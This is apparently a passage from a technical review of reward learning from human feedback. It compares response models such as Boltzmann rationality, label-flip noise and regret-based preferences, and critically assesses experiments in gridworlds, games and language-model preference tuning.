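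Roughly, the concavity condition requires that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise never makes it attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 gridworld that violates it. Going up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up is compatible with two separate ranges of values. The label-flip formula can also violate the condition. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the logarithm of the predicted probability levels off when the scores strongly contradict the label, and it stops being concave once the scores differ by more than about 1.5 in the direction opposite to the label.

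Hong and colleagues then simulated people with several biases. In 8 × 4 gridworlds, some people underestimated a 30% risk of slipping and others undervalued later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some misjudged the power of the thrusters and others were still learning to play. In every case the reward error grew with the divergence, without sudden jumps. The theory also bounds the divergence for particular biases, but only loosely. With the gridworld's five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula multiplies the error in the person's beliefs about where moves lead by 75,000.

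Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, used it as the demonstrator, and gave the learner response models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the imitation itself. The closer the response model was to the imitation, the smaller the reward error. This is reassuring because the researchers hadn't designed the players' biases. However, the last response model in the series was correct because it was the demonstrator itself, and researchers who try to improve a model of people in practice don't know which changes will make it more accurate.

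All of these experiments had a single unknown number, either the size of one reward or the position of the landing pad. In the gridworlds the learner considered only values from 1 to 4, so it could not make a sign error. The result is also compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that their best-predicting method produced useless rewards, because Hong and colleagues measure how well the response model predicts behaviour when it receives the true reward. A sign-flipped reward and response model predict behaviour perfectly together, but the response model would do badly with the true reward. Only someone who knows the true reward can calculate this divergence, so designers can't use it to check a jointly learned response model on real people.

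### One value model for four kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one value model to several kinds of feedback, each with its own response model. Combining the feedback should narrow down the values if each kind leaves different things about them uncertain.

| Feedback | How the response model derives it from the reward |
|---|---|
| Preference between two clips | Bradley–Terry model applied to the clips' rewards |
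| Demonstration | Boltzmann rationality: each action's probability is proportional to e^(βQ) |
| Rating | A noisy impression of the clip's reward falls between two thresholds |
| Emergency stop | The chance of a stop rises with the reward that recent bad actions have lost |

The value model gives each action in each situation a mean reward and a variance, which represents uncertainty about the reward. A second network estimates Q, the expected future reward, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. Training maximizes the total log-likelihood of the feedback. Two further terms keep the learned rewards close to a standard normal distribution and consistent with the estimates of Q.

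Baur and colleagues point out that the response models determine how much each kind of feedback counts, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. But a demonstration counts for a lot if the designers assume a high β for demonstrators, so choosing β still means choosing a weight. Baur and colleagues say that designers could infer the noise parameters, but in the experiments they fix β and the sensitivity of the stops in advance. They list the rating thresholds among the learned parameters, although their pseudocode updates only the two networks. The method as tested is therefore joint learning only to a small extent.

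The benchmarks were three gridworlds and three control tasks: Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. Each score is an average over ten runs.

| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
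| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination of all four kinds of feedback did clearly better than the single methods on the gridworlds, but it also had more data. It used 64 preferences, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration on each grid, while each single method used only its own part of this feedback. Baur and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every method got the same total amount of feedback, 64 items on most tasks. The combination then scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the three grids, while preferences alone scored 59.0, 70.0 and 74.5. Demonstrations and ratings together did best on the first two grids, with 99.1 and 88.2. On the control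 tasks, the combination of all four was still among the best. So different kinds of feedback can complement each other, but using all four is not always best when the total amount of feedback is small.

Joint fitting clearly outperformed training a separate value model on each kind of feedback and averaging the results. On the cliff grid, for example, averaging scored 54.9 and joint fitting scored 100.

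Baur and colleagues also used the EPIC distance to compare the learned rewards with the true ones on the grids. This distance ignores scale, added constants and certain other differences that don't affect the best behaviour. It equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions after removing those differences. With all four kinds of feedback, the distances were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.52, which correspond to correlations of about 0.54, 0.71 and 0.46. A system can therefore behave perfectly on the cliff grid with rewards that are only moderately correlated with the true ones, but the remaining errors could matter more on a different task.

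The simulated feedback in these experiments closely matched the model's assumptions. The program simulating the person generated preferences by the Bradley–Terry rule, demonstrations by Boltzmann rationality, ratings from a noisy impression and thresholds, and stops from the same kind of formula that the learner used. The main results therefore show how well the method recovers rewards when its response models have the right form.

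Baur and colleagues tested wrong assumptions about each type of feedback separately. In the test for preferences, the learner assumed β = 5, while the simulated person had β = 0.01. For two clips that differ by one point, the learner's β predicts that the person will choose the better one 99.3% of the time, but the person chose it 50.2% of the time. In the other tests, the researchers made demonstrations, ratings and stops unreliable in similar ways.

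| Feedback that the learner trusted wrongly | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Preferences | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The learner performed well with nearly random preferences, ratings or stops, but not with an unreliable demonstration. On each grid, one demonstrated path outweighed 384 other pieces of feedback because the learner assumed that the demonstrator was very rational. On the sparse grid, the average of 50.0 and its reported standard error are what we would expect if five runs succeeded completely and five failed. The tests mostly add noise or make the simulated person less responsive than the learner assumes, and none gives that person a systematic bias towards the wrong thing.

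### Where the simulated people come from

In most simulations, researchers simulate the person with a formula chosen from a short list. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a 2025 forerunner of MAVRL, provides software that generates six kinds of feedback. For preferences, many robotics studies use the "irrational teachers" of B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. These simulated teachers can answer noisily, give more weight to the end of a clip, flip labels by accident, skip questions, or call similar clips equal. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts these behaviors, but for simulated users who rate single clips instead of comparing two.

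A method can look best simply because the simulated teacher follows the response model that the method assumes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses two of these teachers, one that follows the Bradley–Terry rule and one that flips 10% or 15% of its labels at random. A learner that estimates β has the right response model for the first teacher, and a learner that estimates η has the right one for the second.

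The settings of a response model can introduce the same dependence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people pay more attention to some features of a task than to others, and represents this with a high and a low rationality coefficient. It chose both values by testing them on simulated human feedback, so they suit the simulated people. Whether they suit real people depends on how similar real people are to the simulated ones.

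Simulated people also tend to lack certain kinds of error. Filan pointed out that many human biases are false beliefs about the world, whereas Shah's set-up assumed an accurate world model. Shah replied that the network could learn one distorted model of how moves work, but agreed that this differs from a person misreading a particular situation. People also change as they gain experience. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumed that their behavior follows a fixed pattern over time. The partly trained learners in Hong and colleagues' work also stay at one stage of training while they give demonstrations.

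A few studies test the same method with both simulated and real people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did so on seven sets of simulated robot data. The average score was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the differences were small, but on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. One could not have predicted this drop from the scripted results, where the method scored highest on that task.

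## Studies with human participants

Researchers can collect feedback from real people and still know the reward, as they would in a simulation. They teach participants a small game and what each outcome in it is worth, then ask them to play it or to pick the better of two clips. The learning program receives only this feedback, and the researchers compare the values it infers with the ones they taught. Because the mistakes and shortcuts in the feedback come from the participants, a method can't do well merely because a simulated person follows its response model.

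The drawback is that participants express assigned values. Everyone gets the same simple values, so disagreements like the one between the two pork-roast judges can't arise, and nobody has to work out what they want. If someone misremembers what a coin is worth, the program treats this mistake about values as a mistake in answering. Researchers also tend to exclude people who fail checks of attention or understanding, which removes some of the errors that a response model is supposed to capture.

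### Calibrating β on known rewards

Most earlier work set β to 1 or another fixed number for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether designers should estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. The same person may steer erratically under time pressure but compare two finished paths reliably.

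The method first calibrates β on known rewards, then holds it fixed while inferring an unknown reward from new feedback. In the simulations, the first stage used four known rewards with five pieces of feedback on each, and the second used five pieces of feedback on a new reward.

The program never has to estimate β and the values at the same time, so this isn't joint learning. Ghosal and colleagues chose calibration for its simplicity, and note that one could instead estimate β from feedback about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. That might well work in their gridworld, because the squares of its four tile rewards always add up to 1, which fixes the scale, and β is always positive, which fixes the sign.

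When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the calibrated β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and the inferred rewards were about as good as with the true β. Assuming β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that, but did little harm when they were more consistent.

The asymmetry arises because a high β makes mistakes seem almost impossible. Suppose a person picks the worse of two paths, and their true rewards differ by one point. Under the true reward, a program that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 27%. At β = 5 the probability is 0.7%, and at β = 10 it is 0.005%, so the program will reject the true reward in favor of almost any other that makes the choice likely. A β that is too low only makes the program learn more slowly.

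Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to underestimate β rather than overestimate it. One of their supporting propositions is that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the program assumes. This seems to be wrong as stated. Suppose that red tiles are worth 0.6 and blue tiles 0.8, and the person correctly prefers a path with one extra red tile to an otherwise identical path. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue makes that choice more probable than the true reward does, at any positive β.

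The simulations still support the advice when the measure is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred values, but the squared error in the inferred rewards did rise when β was too low. Underestimating β can also do harm when the program chooses which feedback to request. With a true β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, a program that assumed 1 for all three chose its questions badly. Demonstrations are the most informative feedback when the person is very rational, but comparisons are more informative when the person is erratic, because a well-chosen pair leaves out the many options that would reveal little about the reward.

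### A fitted β when people are biased

The simulations also included people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Some undervalued later rewards, some attended mainly to the most intense moments, and some overrated the chance of good outcomes. Calibrating β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the third. For people with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the calibrated β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1.

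A fitted β seems to help here mostly by giving biased choices less weight. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5, its performance came closer to that of the calibrated β for short-sighted people, and when they raised it to 5, the gap widened. The program doesn't learn what the bias is, so it can't correct for it.

Optimism was harder partly because the best-fitting β changed with the reward, so a β calibrated on one task didn't suit the next. With extreme short-sightedness, β was stable and the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely, but the method did worse than an exact model of the bias. Nearly all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well, so the good fit was little help in identifying the right one.

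### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

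The researchers calibrated β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each reward, for a total of 35 trials. The calibrated β performed better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, more clearly, when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

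These results are evidence that calibration can help with errors that were not simulated, but they come from seven people. The error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, and if the significance tests do too, the p-values are probably too small. All participants gave their demonstrations before their comparisons, so practice may have contributed to the better comparisons. β = 1 is a weak baseline because its meaning depends on the units of the reward. A single β fitted to both kinds of feedback would have been a better test of whether each kind needs its own.

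### Which score do people respond to?

Calibrating β shows how sharply people respond to differences in a score, but the designers still have to decide which score that is. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the agent acted. In a game without chance, their measure is

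regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

Here V is the value function in the reinforcement-learning sense, meaning the most reward obtainable from a position onwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips start five steps from the goal. The first clip shows two steps towards the goal and the second shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first.

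Using regret complicates training because V depends on the rewards that the program is still learning. Each update to the value model changes which behaviour is best, and so changes the response model's predictions. To avoid solving the whole game again after each update, Knox and colleagues prepare a set of policies in advance. For each policy, they record how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick road, it would collect from each position. Multiplying these amounts by the current reward weights gives a quick estimate of V.

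### What regret can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes unlimited data on every pair of clips of a given length, and a person who picks the clip with lower regret more than half the time. Any reward function that fits these data perfectly must rank the clips in the same order as the true one. The top-ranked clips have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in every situation. The learned reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the true reward, although its values may differ.

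The theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it takes the response model as given. It rules out the sign flip by assuming that people favour lower regret. It also assumes that people recognize optimal play, which is less likely in a difficult task.

Even with unlimited data, summed reward can fail to identify the best behaviour. If we add two points to every step in the example above, the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1. Two clips of equal length still differ by the same total, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless only when every course of action lasts equally long.

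Another problem is that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who always prefers the higher total will rank winning first, safety second and losing last. They would give the same ranking if the win were 9 points, but the gamble is worth taking only when it is 11. Noisy answers would help, because how often someone prefers one outcome to another shows how far apart the two are.

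### Predicting choices in a delivery game

To see which rule real people follow, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who understood the task poorly or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

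Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did. The average penalty (the negative log-probability of the recorded answer) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. These correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so both rules left most of the variation unexplained. Some of it was unavoidable, because participants could call two clips equal and any model receives a penalty of at least 0.69 for such an answer. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position, as regret predicts.

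The policies showed a similar difference. With between about 18 and 90 preferences for training, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did. With about 180 or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving, and regret scored slightly higher in nearly every case. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve summed reward's performance, and without that batch summed reward did worse than random driving.

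The researchers chose the response model in advance, so only the value model learns from the feedback in this comparison. The comparison still shows that the choice of response model can affect how well the learned values work, even with the same values and data.

### Annotators' beliefs about the system

The regret rule assumes that people judge an action as if every later action will be optimal. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people consider what the system in training will manage to do. Suppose a cliff road earns one point if the car drives it well and loses one if it doesn't, while a detour earns nothing. Two annotators who agree on these scores can still give opposite answers. One who expects the car to succeed 90% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it, while one who expects success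 40% of the time values it at −0.2 and prefers the detour.

In the experiment, one group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Participants judged the clips by their own values, so the researchers could measure how answers shifted but not whether the answers were right.

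People who watched the crash gave more cautious answers than those who watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious roughly two-thirds of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The result is suggestive, but the analysis has some weaknesses. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 per group. They kept only answers given with extreme confidence, although the videos may have affected people's confidence. In written comments, participants did rate the crashing car's skills lower, but a crash might also make people care more about safety in general. The experiment can't fully separate that change in values from a change in beliefs about the car.

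If beliefs do matter, a response model that fits at the start of training may not fit later. Annotators who watch a system improve might start choosing faster driving, and a program with a fixed response model would infer that they now value speed more. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative recordings of the current system before they answer. They distinguish this from manipulation, such as hiding the system's failures in order to influence the answers.

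Accurate beliefs about how randomly the system acted didn't always produce the best policy in their simulations. They did when the system took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. When it did so 10% of the time, the policy learned from labels based on perfect play earned 3.1 points, and the one learned from labels based on the true rate earned 1.5.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers can also try to make people answer the way the response model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game and variants of it. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or regret, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to prompt answers based on summed reward, and "Which path reflects better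 decision-making?" to prompt answers based on regret.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (treated / control) | Answers closer to the rule? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the clip's score | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the clip's score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach the rule, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
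| Teach the rule, new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the score requires already knowing the reward, so only teaching and rewording could work in practice. Most of these groups had nine or ten people, and the judgements in the last column come from comparing performance curves without a formal test.

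Two results show that a better-fitting response model is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning better values. In the original game, people who learned to use summed reward followed that rule more closely, but the program learned worse rewards from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of summed reward, which remain even if people follow the rule perfectly. In the new game, teaching people to use regret led to better learned rewards, although their answers fitted the rule no better than the control group's.

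Teaching regret may have failed to carry over because the calculation is tiring. Participants who learned it reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned summed reward. Teaching regret also had less room to help, because untrained people in the new game already followed regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward. This supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues.

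Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count lucky outcomes as well as good decisions. It did not significantly shift their answers towards that rule, but it did significantly shift them towards regret.

The interventions aim to change how people answer without changing what they value. A study that assigns participants their values can't test whether this works, because the participants have no stake in what a coin is worth. Someone who learns to judge real advice by its immediate outcomes might start to care more about immediate outcomes.

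### Few studies fit both models to people's answers

Studies that jointly fit a value model and a response model to real people's feedback, and check the results against known values, appear to be rare. Some recent work on flexible response models still simulates the people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each recorded preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β for the preferences more likely to be biased. The researchers simulated these preferences by taking test questions designed to elicit biases and, by default, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. The language model's estimates determine β before the value model is trained, so this is another two-stage method. For one dataset, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each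 bias to find the biases for which the estimates pointed in the wrong direction, and reversed those estimates.

Research on perception comes closer to joint learning. *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks* (2021) uses people's responses to jointly estimate their perceptual uncertainty, the variability of their actions, and the costs they attach to errors and effort. The costs correspond to values, while perceptual uncertainty and action variability belong to the response model. A person who consistently falls short of a target may be misjudging it, saving effort, or avoiding an overshoot they consider worse. Experimenters can measure perceptual uncertainty in a separate test and use the result to constrain the other estimates.

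Preferences between clips or texts can rarely be measured so directly. One candidate measure is response time, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to learn how strong a preference is, but response time alone can't distinguish a strong preference from close attention.

The data that Ghosal and colleagues collected would allow a small direct test. Researchers could fit β and the reward together to each participant's feedback on one task, then compare the fitted β with the β calibrated on the other four tasks, and the fitted reward with the reward the participant was taught.

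## Training language models on noisy preference data

In the game experiments, participants answered according to values that the researchers had taught them. Chatbot annotators aren't taught such values, so researchers who train language models on their comparisons can't check the learned values against true ones. Instead, they have an AI judge compare the trained chatbot's answers with another chatbot's, test how well the value model predicts labels it wasn't trained on, or reverse some labels themselves and measure how much performance drops.

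In AlpacaEval 2, a common test of the first kind, a language model judges the chatbot's answers to 805 prompts against those of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the chatbot wins, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Such a test would reveal a sign flip, which feedback alone can't, because a chatbot trained on reversed values should lose nearly every comparison. But a good win rate doesn't show that the program estimated people's reliability correctly, or that the labels it discounted were mistakes rather than minority tastes.

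Most of the chatbots in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems, so the results may not carry over to those systems.

### One error rate for a whole dataset

*RE-PO*, which estimates the probability that each label is correct, trained two chatbots, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on answers to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The data don't identify the annotators, so the method treats all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator with a single η. The response model is then the same as Christiano and colleagues', except that training adjusts the error rate.

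That annotator was probably the reward model ArmoRM, since the Llama dataset is called "llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm". Its errors are systematic, such as a bias toward certain styles, but η represents them as random.

The experiments applied the method to four training losses. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry rule, IPO pushes the gap between two answers towards a fixed target, SimPO scores answers by their average log-probability per token, and CPO adds a reward for making the preferred answer more probable. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent, and "Smoothed" means label smoothing, which assumes a small error rate in advance.

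| Loss | Mistral, plain | Mistral, smoothed | Mistral, learned η | Llama, plain | Llama, smoothed | Llama, learned η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

Learning η gave a higher win rate than the plain loss in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average. It also beat label smoothing in six cases, but did worse with CPO on Mistral and with SimPO on Llama. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so some of the smaller gains over the plain loss could be due to chance, although the direction was the same in all eight cases.

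The IPO and CPO rows also mix two changes. To compute a label's probability under any loss L, the method uses

P(recorded preference) = σ(L(reversed label) − L(recorded label))

For DPO this gives back the Bradley–Terry model. IPO's loss is (h − 1/(2b))², where h is the gap between the two answers and b is a setting. Subtracting this from the loss with the answers swapped leaves 2h/b, so the probability is σ(2h/b), which is the Bradley–Terry model again, without IPO's fixed target. CPO's extra reward for the preferred answer likewise becomes a rescaling of the gap. Part of the improvement in these rows may therefore come from replacing the loss, and the DPO rows are the cleanest test. *RE-PO* acknowledges that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of this kind.

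The largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral, depends on the starting value of η and on the update rate, which is the fraction of the way η moves towards each batch's average.

| Update rate | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| 0.01 | 30.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.1 | 35.5 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 28.9 |

Plain DPO had a raw win rate of 28.6%, so the two slowest update rates did slightly worse than not estimating η. The length-controlled win rate averaged 31.3% over the seven alternative settings of starting value and update rate, 2.8 points above plain DPO. The main experiments use the settings that scored best on this benchmark, so the 7.0-point gain probably overstates what a developer would gain on new data.

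Two examples show the kind of label the method discounts. One prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a Korean film. The preferred answer gave the right number, then invented and solved further problems, some of them incorrectly, while the rejected answer gave the number and a one-line explanation. The method estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct. In the other example, the preferred answer also rambled far beyond the question, and the estimate was 1.1%. Both labels do look wrong, and both favor the longer answer, which suggests that their source was systematically biased toward long output. Two chosen examples can't show how often the method discounts correct labels.

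The synthetic-noise test treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, so it shows only that the method can measure a labeller's agreement with GPT-4o, including when the researchers randomly corrupt the labels.

### Two estimates of the same people's reliability

MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 people, identifies its annotators, so each can have their own η. Adding these separate values to DPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. When *RE-PO* repeated the evaluation with a DeepSeek model as the judge, the gains were nearly the same, at 4.1 and 2.7 points. The baseline was plain DPO, so these results don't show whether distinguishing between annotators helps. Testing that would require a run in which all 227 people shared one η.

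Most of the learned reliabilities are close to 1, but some people score much lower. The main cluster moves closer to 1 when η starts higher, and it is usually tighter with Llama as the chatbot than with Mistral. Since the people and their labels are the same in every run, the estimates depend partly on the starting value and on which language model the annotators agree with.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes the same 227 people rather differently, using only their judgments of helpfulness. Each person has a 3×3 confusion matrix, with a row and a column each for preferring A, preferring B and calling a tie. A person's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of giving the right label in each case. The mean is 0.646, and most people fall between 0.5 and 0.8. These scores are not on the same scale as η,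 because someone who labels at random would score 0.33 here and 0.5 there. The lowest scores, below 0.4, belong mainly to people who labelled very few comparisons, so a low score can reflect too little data rather than carelessness.

The method also weights each training pair by how far the reliable annotators agree. Let H be the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote in bits, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. In its simplest form the weight is

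½(tanh(1 − H) + 1)

A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88. If five equally reliable people split three to two, H is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51. The weighting restores some of the information about confidence that is lost by keeping only the most probable label, though an evenly split pair still gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

The experiments covered two datasets, two chatbots (Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three losses. The length-controlled win rate rose in all twelve combinations, with a median gain of 2.4 points. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, it rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the same chatbot's score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Four of the 36 scores fell, all of them for Qwen and none by more than 1.1 points.

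The largest gain in length-controlled win rate was for Llama with SimPO on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, where it rose from 28.6% to 40.3%. Ordinary SimPO training on this dataset cut the Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. The reliability-aware version recovered only to 26.1%, which is still below the model's score before any preference training.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the method treats the first rating listed for each answer as coming from "annotator 1", the second as coming from "annotator 2", and so on up to six, although different people may have given the ratings in each position. The gains persist even so, which suggests that knowing who gave each rating doesn't fully explain them. The method may also help by discarding more of the pairs that annotators disagree on. On MultiPref, it classifies 29.0% of pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% for an unweighted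 vote, and ties aren't used in training.

Some further runs with Llama and DPO on MultiPref bear on this.

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 35.6 |
| Unweighted vote, without the annotators' least confident judgments | 36.1 |
| Unweighted vote, with agreement weights | 35.8 |
| Labels from the confusion matrices, without weights | 37.5 |
| Labels from the confusion matrices, with weights | 38.3 |

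Most of the gain comes from the confusion matrices, and dropping the pairs annotators were least confident about doesn't reproduce it. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those on which annotators were most evenly split.

### A rationality coefficient for each age group

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun estimated β from facts about the annotator. They used PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, and turned the ratings from the first turn of each conversation into 42,306 comparisons. They took the text features from OPT-1.3B, a small pretrained language model, and the annotator features from each person's profile.

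| Annotator characteristic | Estimated effect on β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Located in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used language models | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

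The anchor sets the coefficient on the first entry in each person's profile to 1. If that entry is a constant, a reference person has β = 1, and an otherwise identical person aged 55–64 has β = 1.28. Given two answers whose scores differ by one point, the reference person picks the better one 73% of the time and the older person 78%. Fluency in English adds only 0.2 percentage points. If the first entry instead marks a demographic group, the anchor builds in the assumption that belonging to this group makes people more rational. A person outside the group, with the baseline value of every other characteristic, would then have β = 0 and answer at random.

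The intervals are implausibly narrow. One comparison can provide at most r²/4 units of information about a coefficient of β, where r is the score gap. Even if all 33,845 training comparisons came from people aged 35–44 and had a gap of 1.5, roughly the larger of the paper's two example gaps, the interval would be about ±0.014, three times as wide as the reported one. The comparisons are also not independent, since each person contributed about 28 of them and several can come from the same set of ratings. Liu, Lu and Sun describe all these effects as statistically significant, but the data probably can't support that for the smaller ones.

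They interpret a higher coefficient as more reliable judgment, but it could equally measure agreement with the majority, because all 1,500 people share one value model. Suppose everyone is equally careful, but some people favour answer A by two points and others favour B by two points. If 80% of an older group and 60% of a younger group favour A, the older group chooses A 73% of the time (log-odds 0.99) and the younger group 58% (log-odds 0.31). A single value model with a β for each group would then estimate the older group's β as about three times the younger group's, even though both groups are equally careful.

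The value model may also fit some people's conversations better than others'. PRISM's participants wrote many of their own prompts, so Americans and older people probably asked about different things from everyone else. If the text features suit the topics Americans asked about, the model will predict Americans' choices better and estimate a higher β for them. Liu, Lu and Sun assume that annotators' characteristics are independent of the texts they judge, which is doubtful in this dataset.

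Asking people the same questions twice would help to distinguish carelessness from unusual tastes, because only careless people would contradict themselves.

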